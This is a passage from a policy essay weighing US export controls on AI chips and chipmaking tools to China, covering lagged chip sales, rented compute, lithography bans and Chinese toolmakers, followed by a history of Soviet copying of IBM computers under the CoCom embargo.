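That answer is convincing for chip production today, but less so for software and future investment. Programmers who have no alternative will give Huawei chips more attention, even if the supply is small. An investor deciding whether to pay for a factory that will open in three years has to consider whether Nvidia will be competing for its customers by then, and will value a guaranteed half of the market less than a guarantee of all of it.

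Singleton argues that authorised sales, with Nvidia's support for CUDA, would train Chinese engineers and speed up the move to domestic chips. Huang thinks the same training would keep them on Nvidia's platform. Singleton's letter gives no example of engineers taking their CUDA skills to a Chinese platform, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

### Buying time

Supporters of denial generally do not expect it to work forever. Smith and Burack say that the controls were meant to prolong an American advantage "during a critical period of AI development". Bresnick calls them a "delaying tactic". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts that the controls can delay rivals by more than a few years, because "on longer timescales, they will build their own chips".

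Whether a few years are enough depends on what happens during them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that denial benefits the United States by 10 units a year for four years, but also strengthens China's chip industry, which afterwards harms the United States by 5 units a year. After eight more years, the total harm would begin to exceed the 40 units of benefit. Denial would then look like a mistake, unless the United States had gained something lasting during the first four years.

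Amodei thinks the first country to build powerful AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can help design their successors. In January 2025 he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. By then he thought such AI was likely if progress continued for another year or two, somewhat later than he first forecast. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that closing the gaps in the controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

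Others expect a long contest in which no single model does much to decide the outcome. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why a lead in models should count for more than manufacturing, energy, engineering talent or alliances. Anthropic itself says the competition has no finish line, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. On this view, the chip industry that China builds under denial may matter more than the models it could not train in 2027. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom ICLE also quotes, expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term".

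ICLE treats the speed of AI progress as the most important factor in choosing a policy, but speed matters this much only if denial also strengthens China's chip industry. Amodei says he would oppose sales even if powerful AI were much further off, because China will build its own chips either way and sales only help it in the meantime. If he is right about China, denial does not cause the later harm in the example, and even a modest delay justifies it if the delay is worth more than the lost sales.

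*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, gives a rough estimate of how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two American policies. Under the permissive policy, Chinese companies rent American compute through American cloud companies. Under the strict one, Washington enforces limits on rentals, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

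| American lead in compute | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

The strict policy produces a larger lead in each row. But suppose Huang is right that production would grow slowly under the permissive policy and quickly under the strict one. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. Denial would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with a stronger chip industry. Someone who expects the late 2020s to be decisive could accept that tradeoff, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades probably should not.

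Amodei also argues that the delay would be useful even without a permanent lead, because it would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation to slow the most advanced AI development, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. American companies would also have to slow down for this to work. Amodei thinks that will take common legal rules, since each company otherwise has a commercial reason to use the extra time to get ahead of the others.

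## The case for selling products while withholding the tools to make them

A seller that wants neither free trade nor full denial can sell chips less advanced than its best, rent out computing power instead of selling hardware, or sell chips but withhold the machines that make them. All three compromises give China some American technology, but they are meant to change different parts of Beijing's decision to build its own industry.

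### Chips that lag

Howard Lutnick wanted to sell China a chip slightly better than the best it could make. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, would instead tie what China can buy to the best American technology. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, an essay from early 2026, he proposes "a clear sliding scale of performance" for chips and chipmaking tools, which officials would raise as the industry's best products improved. He sees the decision to license the H200, a chip more than 18 months behind Nvidia's best, as a move in that direction.

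Both men want China to stay behind while imports take customers from Huawei, which makes a home industry more expensive to keep going. But their rules give very different results if Huawei does badly, because a fixed lag helps China most when its own industry is weakest. Suppose the best American chip scores 100 today, that score doubles every two years, and each new chip goes on sale in China two years late. Huawei's chip scores 30. In four years the best American chip will score 400 and China will be able to buy one that scores 200. If Huawei's chip still scores 30, the import will be almost seven times as good, whereas Lutnick would offer something just above 30. If Huawei's chip has reached 220, few customers will want the import, and Washington will have to shorten the lag or lose the market.

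Neither rule limits how many chips China buys. Triolo points out that Chinese companies can get "good enough" results from larger numbers of weaker chips. He means this as a criticism of the existing controls, but it applies equally to his own proposal if the aim is to limit China's total compute.

The United States has already tried lagged sales with chipmaking tools. For years it let China buy better tools as the technology advanced, but several years after everyone else, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Biden administration said it would end the policy. By 2023 Chinese toolmakers still supplied only 9.6% of the equipment bought in China, or 15% by another estimate, which is roughly what a supporter of lagged sales would hope for. But Beijing had adopted self-sufficiency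 plans in 2006 and 2015, while the policy was in force, so access to older tools did not stop it from trying. The low share may also be due more to the difficulty of making the tools than to competition from imports.

*The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China* proposes returning to a version of that policy, with the aim of keeping Chinese chipmaking about two generations, or two to four years, behind. The new version would withhold only advanced tools from particular companies, and only together with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

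### Rented compute

The researchers at the Center for a New American Security who compared chips to generators preferred renting out access to chips over selling them, because the provider can end a rental. Suppose a laboratory owns chips that last five years and replaces a fifth of them annually. If the seller cuts it off, the laboratory still has about 80% of its compute a year later, whereas a laboratory that rents all its compute has none the day after a cutoff.

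Renting is therefore meant to make the loss from a cut-off (L in the earlier inequality) larger and more immediate. That increases the seller's leverage, but like any threat to stop supply, it also gives Beijing a stronger reason to have its own chips ready.

Renting can also fail because the company able to cut off access may not be American. Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, train models on American chips in data centres in third countries. The owner of such a data centre wants to keep its customers, so Washington needs legal power over the owner, which it sought with its November 2026 rule on remote access. Beijing can also tell Chinese companies not to rent, or to rent only while they move their work to domestic chips.

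### Chips without the machines

Withholding the tools is the most popular of the three compromises, partly because people who disagree about chips can agree on it. In May 2025, David Sacks called the ban on selling China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines "the single most important export control" in semiconductors (Fang, 2025, *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*). Two months later, he defended H20 sales. That August, a commentary in UnHerd proposed keeping strict limits on cutting-edge manufacturing equipment while letting American companies sell chips to China and having them reinvest the profits.

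Withholding the tools is meant to make a home chip industry less useful as insurance against a cut-off. In the earlier example, an industry that would prevent 60% of the loss was worth building once the yearly risk of a cut-off passed one in six. If a lack of tools reduces that 60% to 20%, the industry is worth building only if the risk is above one in two. Chip sales are supposed to keep the perceived risk below that level.

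But Beijing has to make the same decision about tools, which have already been cut off, and there even a poor substitute may be worth paying for. Triolo argues that each Chinese factory barred from buying foreign tools becomes an "incubator" for Chinese toolmakers, because it has to try their machines and help improve them. The ban on tools may also convince Beijing that chips will be next, which would undo the reassurance that chip sales were meant to provide. The strategy works only if China cannot replace the missing tools, obtain them elsewhere or do without them.

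### Why lithography is the hardest tool to replace

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer it may deposit a thin film, print a pattern with light, etch away unwanted material and polish the surface flat. Printing the pattern is called lithography, and a modern chip of the 7-nanometre class needs more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. Each pattern has to line up with those beneath it. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, keeps the misalignment to 2.5 nanometres while printing 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). A competing machine has to match both that precision and that speed for months.

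DUV machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through lenses. The more advanced "immersion" type puts water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it print finer lines. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which almost every material absorbs, so they need mirrors instead of lenses. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes lasers striking molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors that take months to make. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019.

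Chinese companies have made much more progress with other tools. According to figures Fang cites from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Chinese suppliers' share of the world market for deposition tools rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024. Their share of polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to nearly 11% a year later, and they had 11% of dry etching tools in 2024. They gained almost nothing in lithography. Even among i-line machines, a simple type for older chips, the Chinese company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) had only 4%.

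China does not need EUV for every advanced chip, however. A factory can expose the same layer two, three or four times on an immersion DUV machine to get finer features than one exposure allows, a method called multi-patterning. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produces advanced chips for Huawei this way. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that multi-patterning takes one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as EUV production in Taiwan. So the EUV ban makes Chinese AI chips slower and more expensive to produce, and how many China can make depends partly on how many DUV machines it can get.

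### Controls in stages

China could still buy many chipmaking machines, because the United States and its allies withheld the best ones first and left the next best on sale. In July 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for an EUV machine bound for SMIC. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer in China. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but restricted only items "uniquely required" for the most advanced chips, so the restriction did not cover tools that could also make older chips.

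The controls of October 2022 went much further, covering advanced chipmaking tools for all of China and limiting what American citizens could do for Chinese factories. Until then, Allen writes, foreign toolmakers had trained Chinese engineers, helped plan and troubleshoot advanced production lines, and sometimes done contract research for their customers.

Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the US export controls in January 2023, but the Dutch did not extend their rules to more of the advanced immersion and measuring tools until September 2024. When Washington prepared to control more foreign-made equipment, officials planned to exempt shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* (2024). In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that some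 advanced DUV machines were off limits only to particular Chinese companies, and that any other company in China could buy them.

Chinese factories bought heavily during these delays. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) puts their 2024 purchases from five leading foreign toolmakers at $38 billion. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that these included close to 90 immersion machines, about 70% of all that ASML shipped that year. Allen thinks fear of future controls is the most likely reason for the surge. ASML's chief executive said in July 2024 that Chinese customers still had to "digest" what they had bought, which suggests some of the machines were not yet running. Chinese state-owned companies did much of the buying, and the House committee found that their share of revenue more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 at every toolmaker it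 examined.

Controls imposed after such a buying spree will take years to limit Chinese production. The sellers' main remaining leverage is maintenance, which the machines need about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026 but not yet law by August, would ban both sales and servicing of immersion machines for SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories were already preparing for a ban by using outside engineers and grey-market parts. Allen argues that half measures bring "nearly all of the costs" of an aggressive policy and few of the benefits.

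### The Chinese toolmakers

Naura, China's largest toolmaker, sells etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. Its revenue has quadrupled since 2021, according to Stock Analysis' *NAURA Technology Group Income Statement* (2026). The 2026 figures come from 张's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026), a review of Chinese toolmakers' third-quarter results.

| Period | Naura's revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier |
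|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.7 | 60% |
| 2022 | 14.7 | 52% |
| 2023 | 22.1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 30.1 | 36% |
| 2025 | 39.4 | 31% |
| January to September 2026 | 31.5 | 15% |

Naura's revenue alone doesn't show whether the controls helped it. Its growth rate peaked in 2021, before the main controls, and has fallen every year since, which could mean they had little effect. But the revenue it added each year rose from 5 billion yuan in 2022 to 7.4 billion in 2023, 8 billion in 2024 and 9.3 billion in 2025, which could mean they helped. The figures also include some sales of solar and battery equipment.

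AMEC, a smaller rival that specialises in etching, increased its revenue by 44% in the first half of 2025, to 5 billion yuan. By mid-2026 it had more than 18 billion yuan of unfilled orders. Its profit more than tripled in the first nine months of 2026, but much of that came from gains on shares in other companies.

SMEE has achieved much less. The most advanced lithography machine it ships prints features of about 90 nanometres, and Tom's Hardware reports that no factory has ever put into use the 28-nanometre model it announced in 2023. However, City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) reports that SMEE staff told visitors to a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026 that its machines were in mass production, with "double-digit" annual sales growth.

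Beijing has also guaranteed these companies customers by telling chip factories to buy half their tools from Chinese suppliers. According to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online in December 2025, the rule covers equipment for new capacity, and chipmakers must show through their procurement tenders that they will meet it. The rule is unpublished, but three unnamed people told Reuters that officials usually reject applications that fall short and relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not fully available. The rule applies even where foreign companies may still sell, so some of Naura's recent orders result from Chinese policy and would have come without an American ban.

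The same report has the best evidence that denial also helped. A former Naura employee said that factories like SMIC used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". After the 2023 restrictions, they had no choice. When the American company Lam Research could no longer service its machines, Naura developed a replacement for a worn part in them. It has since begun testing its etching tools on one of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines. This is close to what Triolo means by an incubator.

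China's semiconductor industry association says that domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Caixin Global gives 21% for the second quarter of that year, so the share depends on how it is defined. American Affairs carries a forecast that by 2028 new Chinese factories could probably meet half their needs from domestic suppliers, even without government support.

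The share of chipmaking equipment that China buys at home is not the share of chips it could make alone, because the scarcest tool limits a new advanced production line. A factory with Chinese machines for every step except lithography might have bought 80% of its equipment at home and still be unable to print any chips without ASML. The industry association put the Chinese share above 40% in etching and deposition but at 18% in lithography, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging.

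Chinese immersion machines therefore matter more than Naura's revenue. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026) identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from SMEE and a Huawei-linked start-up. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even 20 is less than a quarter of the number China bought from ASML in 2024. Tom's Hardware adds that the machines depend on imported Japanese components, that an earlier prototype from the start-up resembled a 2008 ASML model, and that the first deliveries are for testing. If the machines work, though, they will give China some protection it previously lacked against a ban on foreign sales and servicing.

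### The Chinese EUV machine

The EUV effort is further from production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype had been generating EUV light since early 2025 but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was the optics, for which ASML relies on the German company Zeiss.

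The prototype also contains parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to Reuters' sources, so gaps in the controls helped make it possible. The same sources said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years. This testimony is unusual because the sources know the project that the restrictions were meant to prevent.

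In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. The source produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts by another method.

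*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that China's announcements of progress were partly meant to persuade Washington and its allies that export controls were pointless. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer interviewed by Reuters, had no doubt that China could do it and saw only "a question of timeline". ASML took eighteen years to get from a prototype to commercial chips, and at that pace a 2025 Chinese prototype would lead to commercial chips in about 2043. China should be faster, since it knows that the method works and has ASML's designs to study, but producing chips in 2030 would mean doing the same work in five years.

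### Complexity or controls

CSIS has published both of the main interpretations of this record. *Designing Out U.S. Technology* says that the controls did not change China's policy but "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. It distinguishes "designing out" American technology, which means getting equivalents from other suppliers, from "designing around" it, which means inventing something that makes it unnecessary. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich apply the idea of designing out to chipmaking tools. They argue that Washington's broad, unilateral controls led Chinese factories to see American suppliers as unreliable and replace them with Chinese, Japanese and other companies, and that the lost revenue weakens American research. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which sell chipmaking equipment, paid for the report.

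Some of the evidence supports them. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to stop using American technology, with more than 800 people working on it full time. More recently, according to Allen's industry sources, Chinese customers have required suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain. But a factory that replaces an American etching machine with a Japanese one still depends on imports. Through 2024, the three largest American toolmakers' revenue also grew faster in China than elsewhere every year, although stockpiling could have hidden a loss of future customers.

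Allen agrees that the controls made Chinese officials and companies want domestic tools more, but he denies that wanting them was enough to build them. China's 2015 plan already called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending at Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the controls. Allen concludes that technical and market complexity predicts China's progress better than export controls do, citing solar cells, which China came to dominate without any American controls on the equipment. The later tool controls also cut off foreign parts and expert help, so they may have slowed the toolmakers while making their customers more eager for domestic tools.

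His explanation fits lithography well, but governments chose to withhold lithography machines because they are so hard to copy. Slow Chinese progress there could therefore result from the ban or from complexity alone. SMEE's i-line machines are a partial check, because China could still buy foreign machines for older chips, and SMEE did badly anyway. Either even simple lithography is very hard, or imports left SMEE with too few customers to improve, as supporters of selling would predict.

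The case for withholding therefore varies from tool to tool. In etching and deposition, Chinese companies were close enough to their foreign competitors to benefit from the customers that the restrictions sent them, and where Japanese companies could still sell, an American ban sent them orders too. In lithography, China still gets most of its capacity from machines that ASML sold it. Selling chips while withholding tools has its best chance of working in lithography, provided the Dutch and Japanese governments take part and the ban covers parts and repairs before Aishengna can supply enough machines.

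## Soviet computing: what buying, copying and embargo each did

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to base its main line of computers on an IBM design, and in the 1980s it was still years behind. Its engineers were copying under embargo, because the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union throughout. The case can therefore be cited as evidence that copying keeps a rival behind, but it can't show what open trade would have done.

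The Soviet Union also bought very few foreign computers. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), the country had about 8,500 digital computers in use and had imported about 200 from the West, or about 2% of the total, and probably fewer than 100 from Eastern Europe. These imports could not have deprived Soviet factories of many customers or much practice, so Soviet computing is a better test of copying and embargo than of buying.

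### Soviet machines before the copying

The Soviet Union began close behind the leaders. Its first stored-program electronic computer, the MESM, started work in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. An improved version of its next large machine, the BESM, was for a time the fastest computer in Europe, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, credits these early machines largely to Soviet engineers, who followed Western work mainly through technical publications.

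The gap widened in the following decade because the two countries wanted computers for different things. American companies found that businesses and government offices would buy computers to keep records, and firms like IBM already sold those customers typewriters and adding machines. The Soviet Union had no such office-machine industry. Its planners and generals saw computers as calculating machines for scientists and engineers, and put much of their effort into analog computers, which represent numbers as voltages and are no use for payrolls. IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorised 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistorised successor, the M-220, in about fifteen years.

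Goodman doesn't blame the embargo for this. Knowledge of the transistor had spread quickly, and he thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them.

The best Soviet design of the 1960s was the BESM-6, which went into production in 1965. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other computer in serial production in the country. It had many features of the British Atlas. It was as fast as Control Data's CDC 3600 but slower than the CDC 6600, which came out in 1963–64. A slow, inadequate memory and unreliable tape drives and printers held it back. Factories built a little over 150 in twelve years.

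Soviet designers had also tried to make a compatible family, a set of computers of different sizes that run the same programs. With such a family, a growing factory can move to a bigger machine without rewriting its software. Their three-model Ural-10 series went into production in 1965, about the same time as IBM's much larger family, System/360. The Urals were hard to program and badly suited to record-keeping. Goodman doubts that Soviet factories made more than 1,000 by 1972, whereas IBM had built over 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

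The failure of the Ural-10 is some evidence against the view that copying ruined a promising industry. The computer was a Soviet design, though IBM's success with the 1400 series had probably prompted it, and its failure helped persuade the planners to copy IBM outright.

### Why the planners chose IBM

By the mid-1960s Soviet leaders wanted computers to help run a slowing economy. They needed a family of compatible machines, and IBM had one that worked. Using its design would also give them access to software on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) gives even more weight to caution, since a proven design removed much of the risk from a very large project.

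The decision to follow System/360 is hard to date. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that about ten years earlier a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked a plan to do so. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with its East European allies. Sergei Lebedev's institute, which had designed the BESM machines, led the project at first. Its 1966 report on the new family cited System/360 with approval, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum.

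Some Soviet specialists found it degrading to copy IBM, and national pride was a reason to prefer a domestic design. East Germany argued for IBM's architecture because its engineers were already working on compatible machines. Goodman lists good experience with imported IBM computers in Eastern Europe among the reasons IBM's architecture was chosen. So a small number of legal sales helped make IBM's design the standard for the whole Soviet bloc. Supporters of chip sales to China hope for something similar today, but IBM got no revenue from the copies and could not have switched them off.

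Copying was also a way to become more self-reliant. According to a declassified American report published by the National Security Archive, Moscow wanted its allies to depend less on Western computers. Poland's own series followed a British design, Hungary had a French licence, and Romania preferred to keep working with France. Moscow persuaded most of them to put their own plans second and share the work on the new family, the Unified System (ES in Russian), often called Ryad ("series"). Dzhermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet technology official, told reporters, "We are not interested simply in buying computers, even if credits are available."

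### What the engineers copied

The ES designers copied System/360's architecture, meaning the instructions a program can use, the data format and the connections to other equipment. If those matched, IBM's software should run. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, called the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication", because the machines did the same job with different parts. He added that nobody anywhere had copied a major computer system down to its components.

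The engineers had to redo much of the design beneath the architecture. A processor carries out each instruction as a sequence of smaller steps, and in most of these machines the steps were stored as microcode. IBM had written its microcode for the speed of its own circuits, so it was practically useless on Soviet ones. The CIA saw signs that the designers of the ES-1020, one of the smallest models, tried to use IBM's microcode, which may explain why the first machines failed. The designers then had to write their own.

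The chips were also hard to copy. Soviet engineers tried to reproduce a family of circuits from the American company Texas Instruments, and their early diagrams were identical to the American ones. American factories added gold to a precise part of each chip to make such circuits switch quickly. Soviet engineers added an extra transistor instead, probably because their factories had not mastered the American process. The CIA judged from the finished circuits that Soviet methods were similar to American ones of five to seven years earlier.

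Soviet designers sometimes trusted Western publications too much. For the large ES-1050 they used circuit boards with twelve layers, when American designers typically used no more than four for a comparable number of parts. Western journals had been full of praise for multilayer boards, and the CIA suspected that Soviet engineers missed that the enthusiasm faded after American companies found how many boards they had to throw away. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

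Software was expected to be the main benefit of copying IBM's computers. The Soviet bloc did adapt IBM's main operating systems, but Western experts thought this took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. The programmers had little experience of testing large systems, and their managers struggled to interest them in such tedious work. They left the commands and messages in English, so some computer operators worked with a dictionary. The copies' compatibility with IBM software varied from country to country. An East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers failed to get an IBM program to run on an ES-1020.

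### Late, expensive and eventually plentiful

Soviet planners wanted serial production of ES computers to begin in 1970, and a deputy head of the state planning commission spoke of 12,000 to 15,000 modern computers in the five years to 1975. The Minsk computer plant delivered a first batch of ES-1020s in early 1972 but then had to redesign the machine. In August 1973 the CIA estimated that the programme was at least three years behind schedule.

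A shortage of parts was one reason for the delay. The CIA estimated that building 3,000 of the simplest ES machines a year would take 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, while the Soviet Union had made 30 to 40 million in 1972 and the military wanted many of those. Magnetic disc units were even scarcer. Meanwhile, the Minsk plant planned to triple production of its older computer, the Minsk-32, to 900 a year.

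Copying did not save much money either. In 1967 a leading Soviet computer scientist put the cost of developing the ES series at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, against about $5 billion for System/360. Soviet sources said that 300,000 people were working on it across the bloc, when the American computer industry employed about 172,000. An early ES-1030 cost about five times as much as its IBM counterpart, again at the official rate. The exchange rate makes these comparisons rough, and the first few machines are always expensive, but the Soviet Union clearly still spent heavily to copy IBM's work.

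By 1979 the results were better than the early reports suggested. Several thousand ES computers were running, although they were still years behind the IBM machines they copied. Goodman ranked Soviet hardware output second only to that of the United States and its factories abroad. Soviet customers could at last get disk storage, usable card readers and printers with Cyrillic letters. Access to IBM's design gave the Soviet Union a bigger computer industry than its own designs had, which is the opposite of what supporters of selling want.

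### What CoCom stopped and what it let through

CoCom's members met in Paris and agreed, without a treaty, on lists of goods, including computers and software, that none of them would sell to communist countries without the others' consent. The first Western computer to reach the Soviet Union was British and arrived in 1959. The controls allowed sales of smaller machines, and several East European countries legally bought small and medium-sized IBM System/360s, which came with software, manuals and the right to join IBM's user group. Goodman thought that seriously trying to withhold the software would have harmed the United States more than the Soviet Union, because thousands of IBM customers worldwide already had it.

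The embargo did more to keep out manufacturing equipment. According to the CIA's 1973 report, Soviet buyers had failed to get a complete integrated-circuit factory, and Washington had refused an American company's request to export two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disc packs. Single machines were easier to get, legally or otherwise. The Soviet Union bought several dozen etching machines for circuit boards, mostly American, and reportedly two whole circuit-board plants from France. The CIA called the West's role in the ES programme "small but crucial".

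During détente Washington approved some much larger sales. IBM supplied computers to manage the Kama River truck plant, the largest heavy-truck factory in the world, and the airline Aeroflot got another big American system. A review board drawn from several American agencies then considered a third large computer, and expressed "serious doubts" in a letter now in the CIA's released files. It thought the Soviet Union could divert this machine to other uses more easily than the other two, that the KGB would use it for surveillance, and that approval would set a precedent for very large systems. These objections concern what the buyer could do with a computer, and the passage doesn't mention the risk that Soviet computer makers would learn from it.

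A U.S. presidential decision in the CIA's files put China under the same computer restrictions as the Soviet Union, instead of stricter ones, and ordered more study of how to control technical information, training and software.

The most notorious sale of the period came in 1972, when the Nixon administration let the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont sell the Soviet Union 164 machine tools for grinding very small, precise bearings. An earlier administration had blocked a similar order. Critics later blamed the machines for improving the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Defense Department had dropped its objection to what was almost certainly this sale without asking whether Switzerland could be persuaded not to sell such equipment.

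By the late 1970s Washington was again blocking computer sales to the Soviet Union. In 1977 the Carter administration turned down Control Data's application to sell a Cyber 76, a powerful scientific computer that the Soviet Union wanted for weather research. This was one of the disputes that led William Norris to defend computer sales. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reported that the next year Carter cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand computer to the news agency Tass in response to the sentencing of Soviet dissidents.

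A Soviet planner could have guarded against a refusal like that of the Cyber 76 by ordering a weaker computer. That would not have prevented the Tass cancellation, which had nothing to do with what the computer could do. A ministry might now lose its computer because of any Soviet trial. This higher yearly risk of a cut-off made a home industry more valuable, even one that made worse machines.

### Products and know-how

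In 1976 a Defense Department task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, argued that the United States was controlling the wrong things and should focus on the know-how needed to design and make products. "Technology is not science and it is not products," its report said. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a paper from Stanford's Hoover History Lab, explains that the task force aimed to preserve an American lead in a few critical areas and accepted that the Soviet Union might eventually catch up.

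The ES computers illustrate Bucy's point. Soviet engineers had the circuit diagrams for chips made by Texas Instruments, Bucy's own company, and could examine the chips themselves, but they apparently did not have the factory process. According to the CIA, finished IBM computers also helped the ES designers less than technical documents did.

It is hard to export products while withholding know-how. In 1987 American analysts found much quieter propellers on Soviet submarines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, recounts that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules. A milling machine is a finished product, but it embodies much of its maker's skill. A navy with priority access to the best engineers can use one without the support of a wider industry, whereas a computer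 needs programmers, repair staff and an office that wants to use it.

The report's own recommendations also went well beyond know-how. It called for controls on computers even for commercial use, because using them would increase the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The argument for controlling fewer things more carefully then led the Defense Department to draw up a longer list, which covered fifteen broad areas of critical technology, from software to underwater systems.

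James Lewis still draws Bucy's distinction in a commentary for CEPA, a Washington think tank. He is very critical of export controls in general, but counts those on designs for military jet engine parts among the few successes, because the United States guarded the know-how as well as the product.

### Putting a number on Western technology

Economists tried to measure how much Western machinery contributed to Soviet industry as a whole. In the 1970s Donald Green and Herbert Levine estimated that a rouble of Western equipment added much more to Soviet output than a rouble of domestic equipment. Martin Weitzman re-examined the question in 1979 and found no statistically reliable difference.

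The dispute over how productive foreign machines were is understandable, because Soviet planners did not hand them out at random. If they sent them to the most important factories, which also got the best workers and most reliable supplies, those factories would have produced more per rouble with Soviet machines too. Even a correct estimate would not show the effect of an American embargo, because, as Levin and colleagues note, West Germany, France and Japan each sold the Soviet Union more advanced technology than the United States did in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

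Estimates of what the controls achieved are even rougher. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, said in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and he did not claim that the controls alone had caused the lead. Soon afterwards the CIA disclosed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats Philip Hanson's study of Soviet imports as authoritative, and Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* is much more confident and says that, "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but Hanson's "probably" seems about right.

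### Imitation, embargo or planning

There are three possible explanations for the Soviet lag. Copying may have meant the Soviet Union could only follow, the embargo may have kept out what it needed, or central planning may have made poor use of whatever it had. The dates in the table below help assess the first explanation. Those in the first three rows come from Goodman, and those in the last row come from the CIA's 1980 report.

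| Step | West | Soviet Union or its allies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
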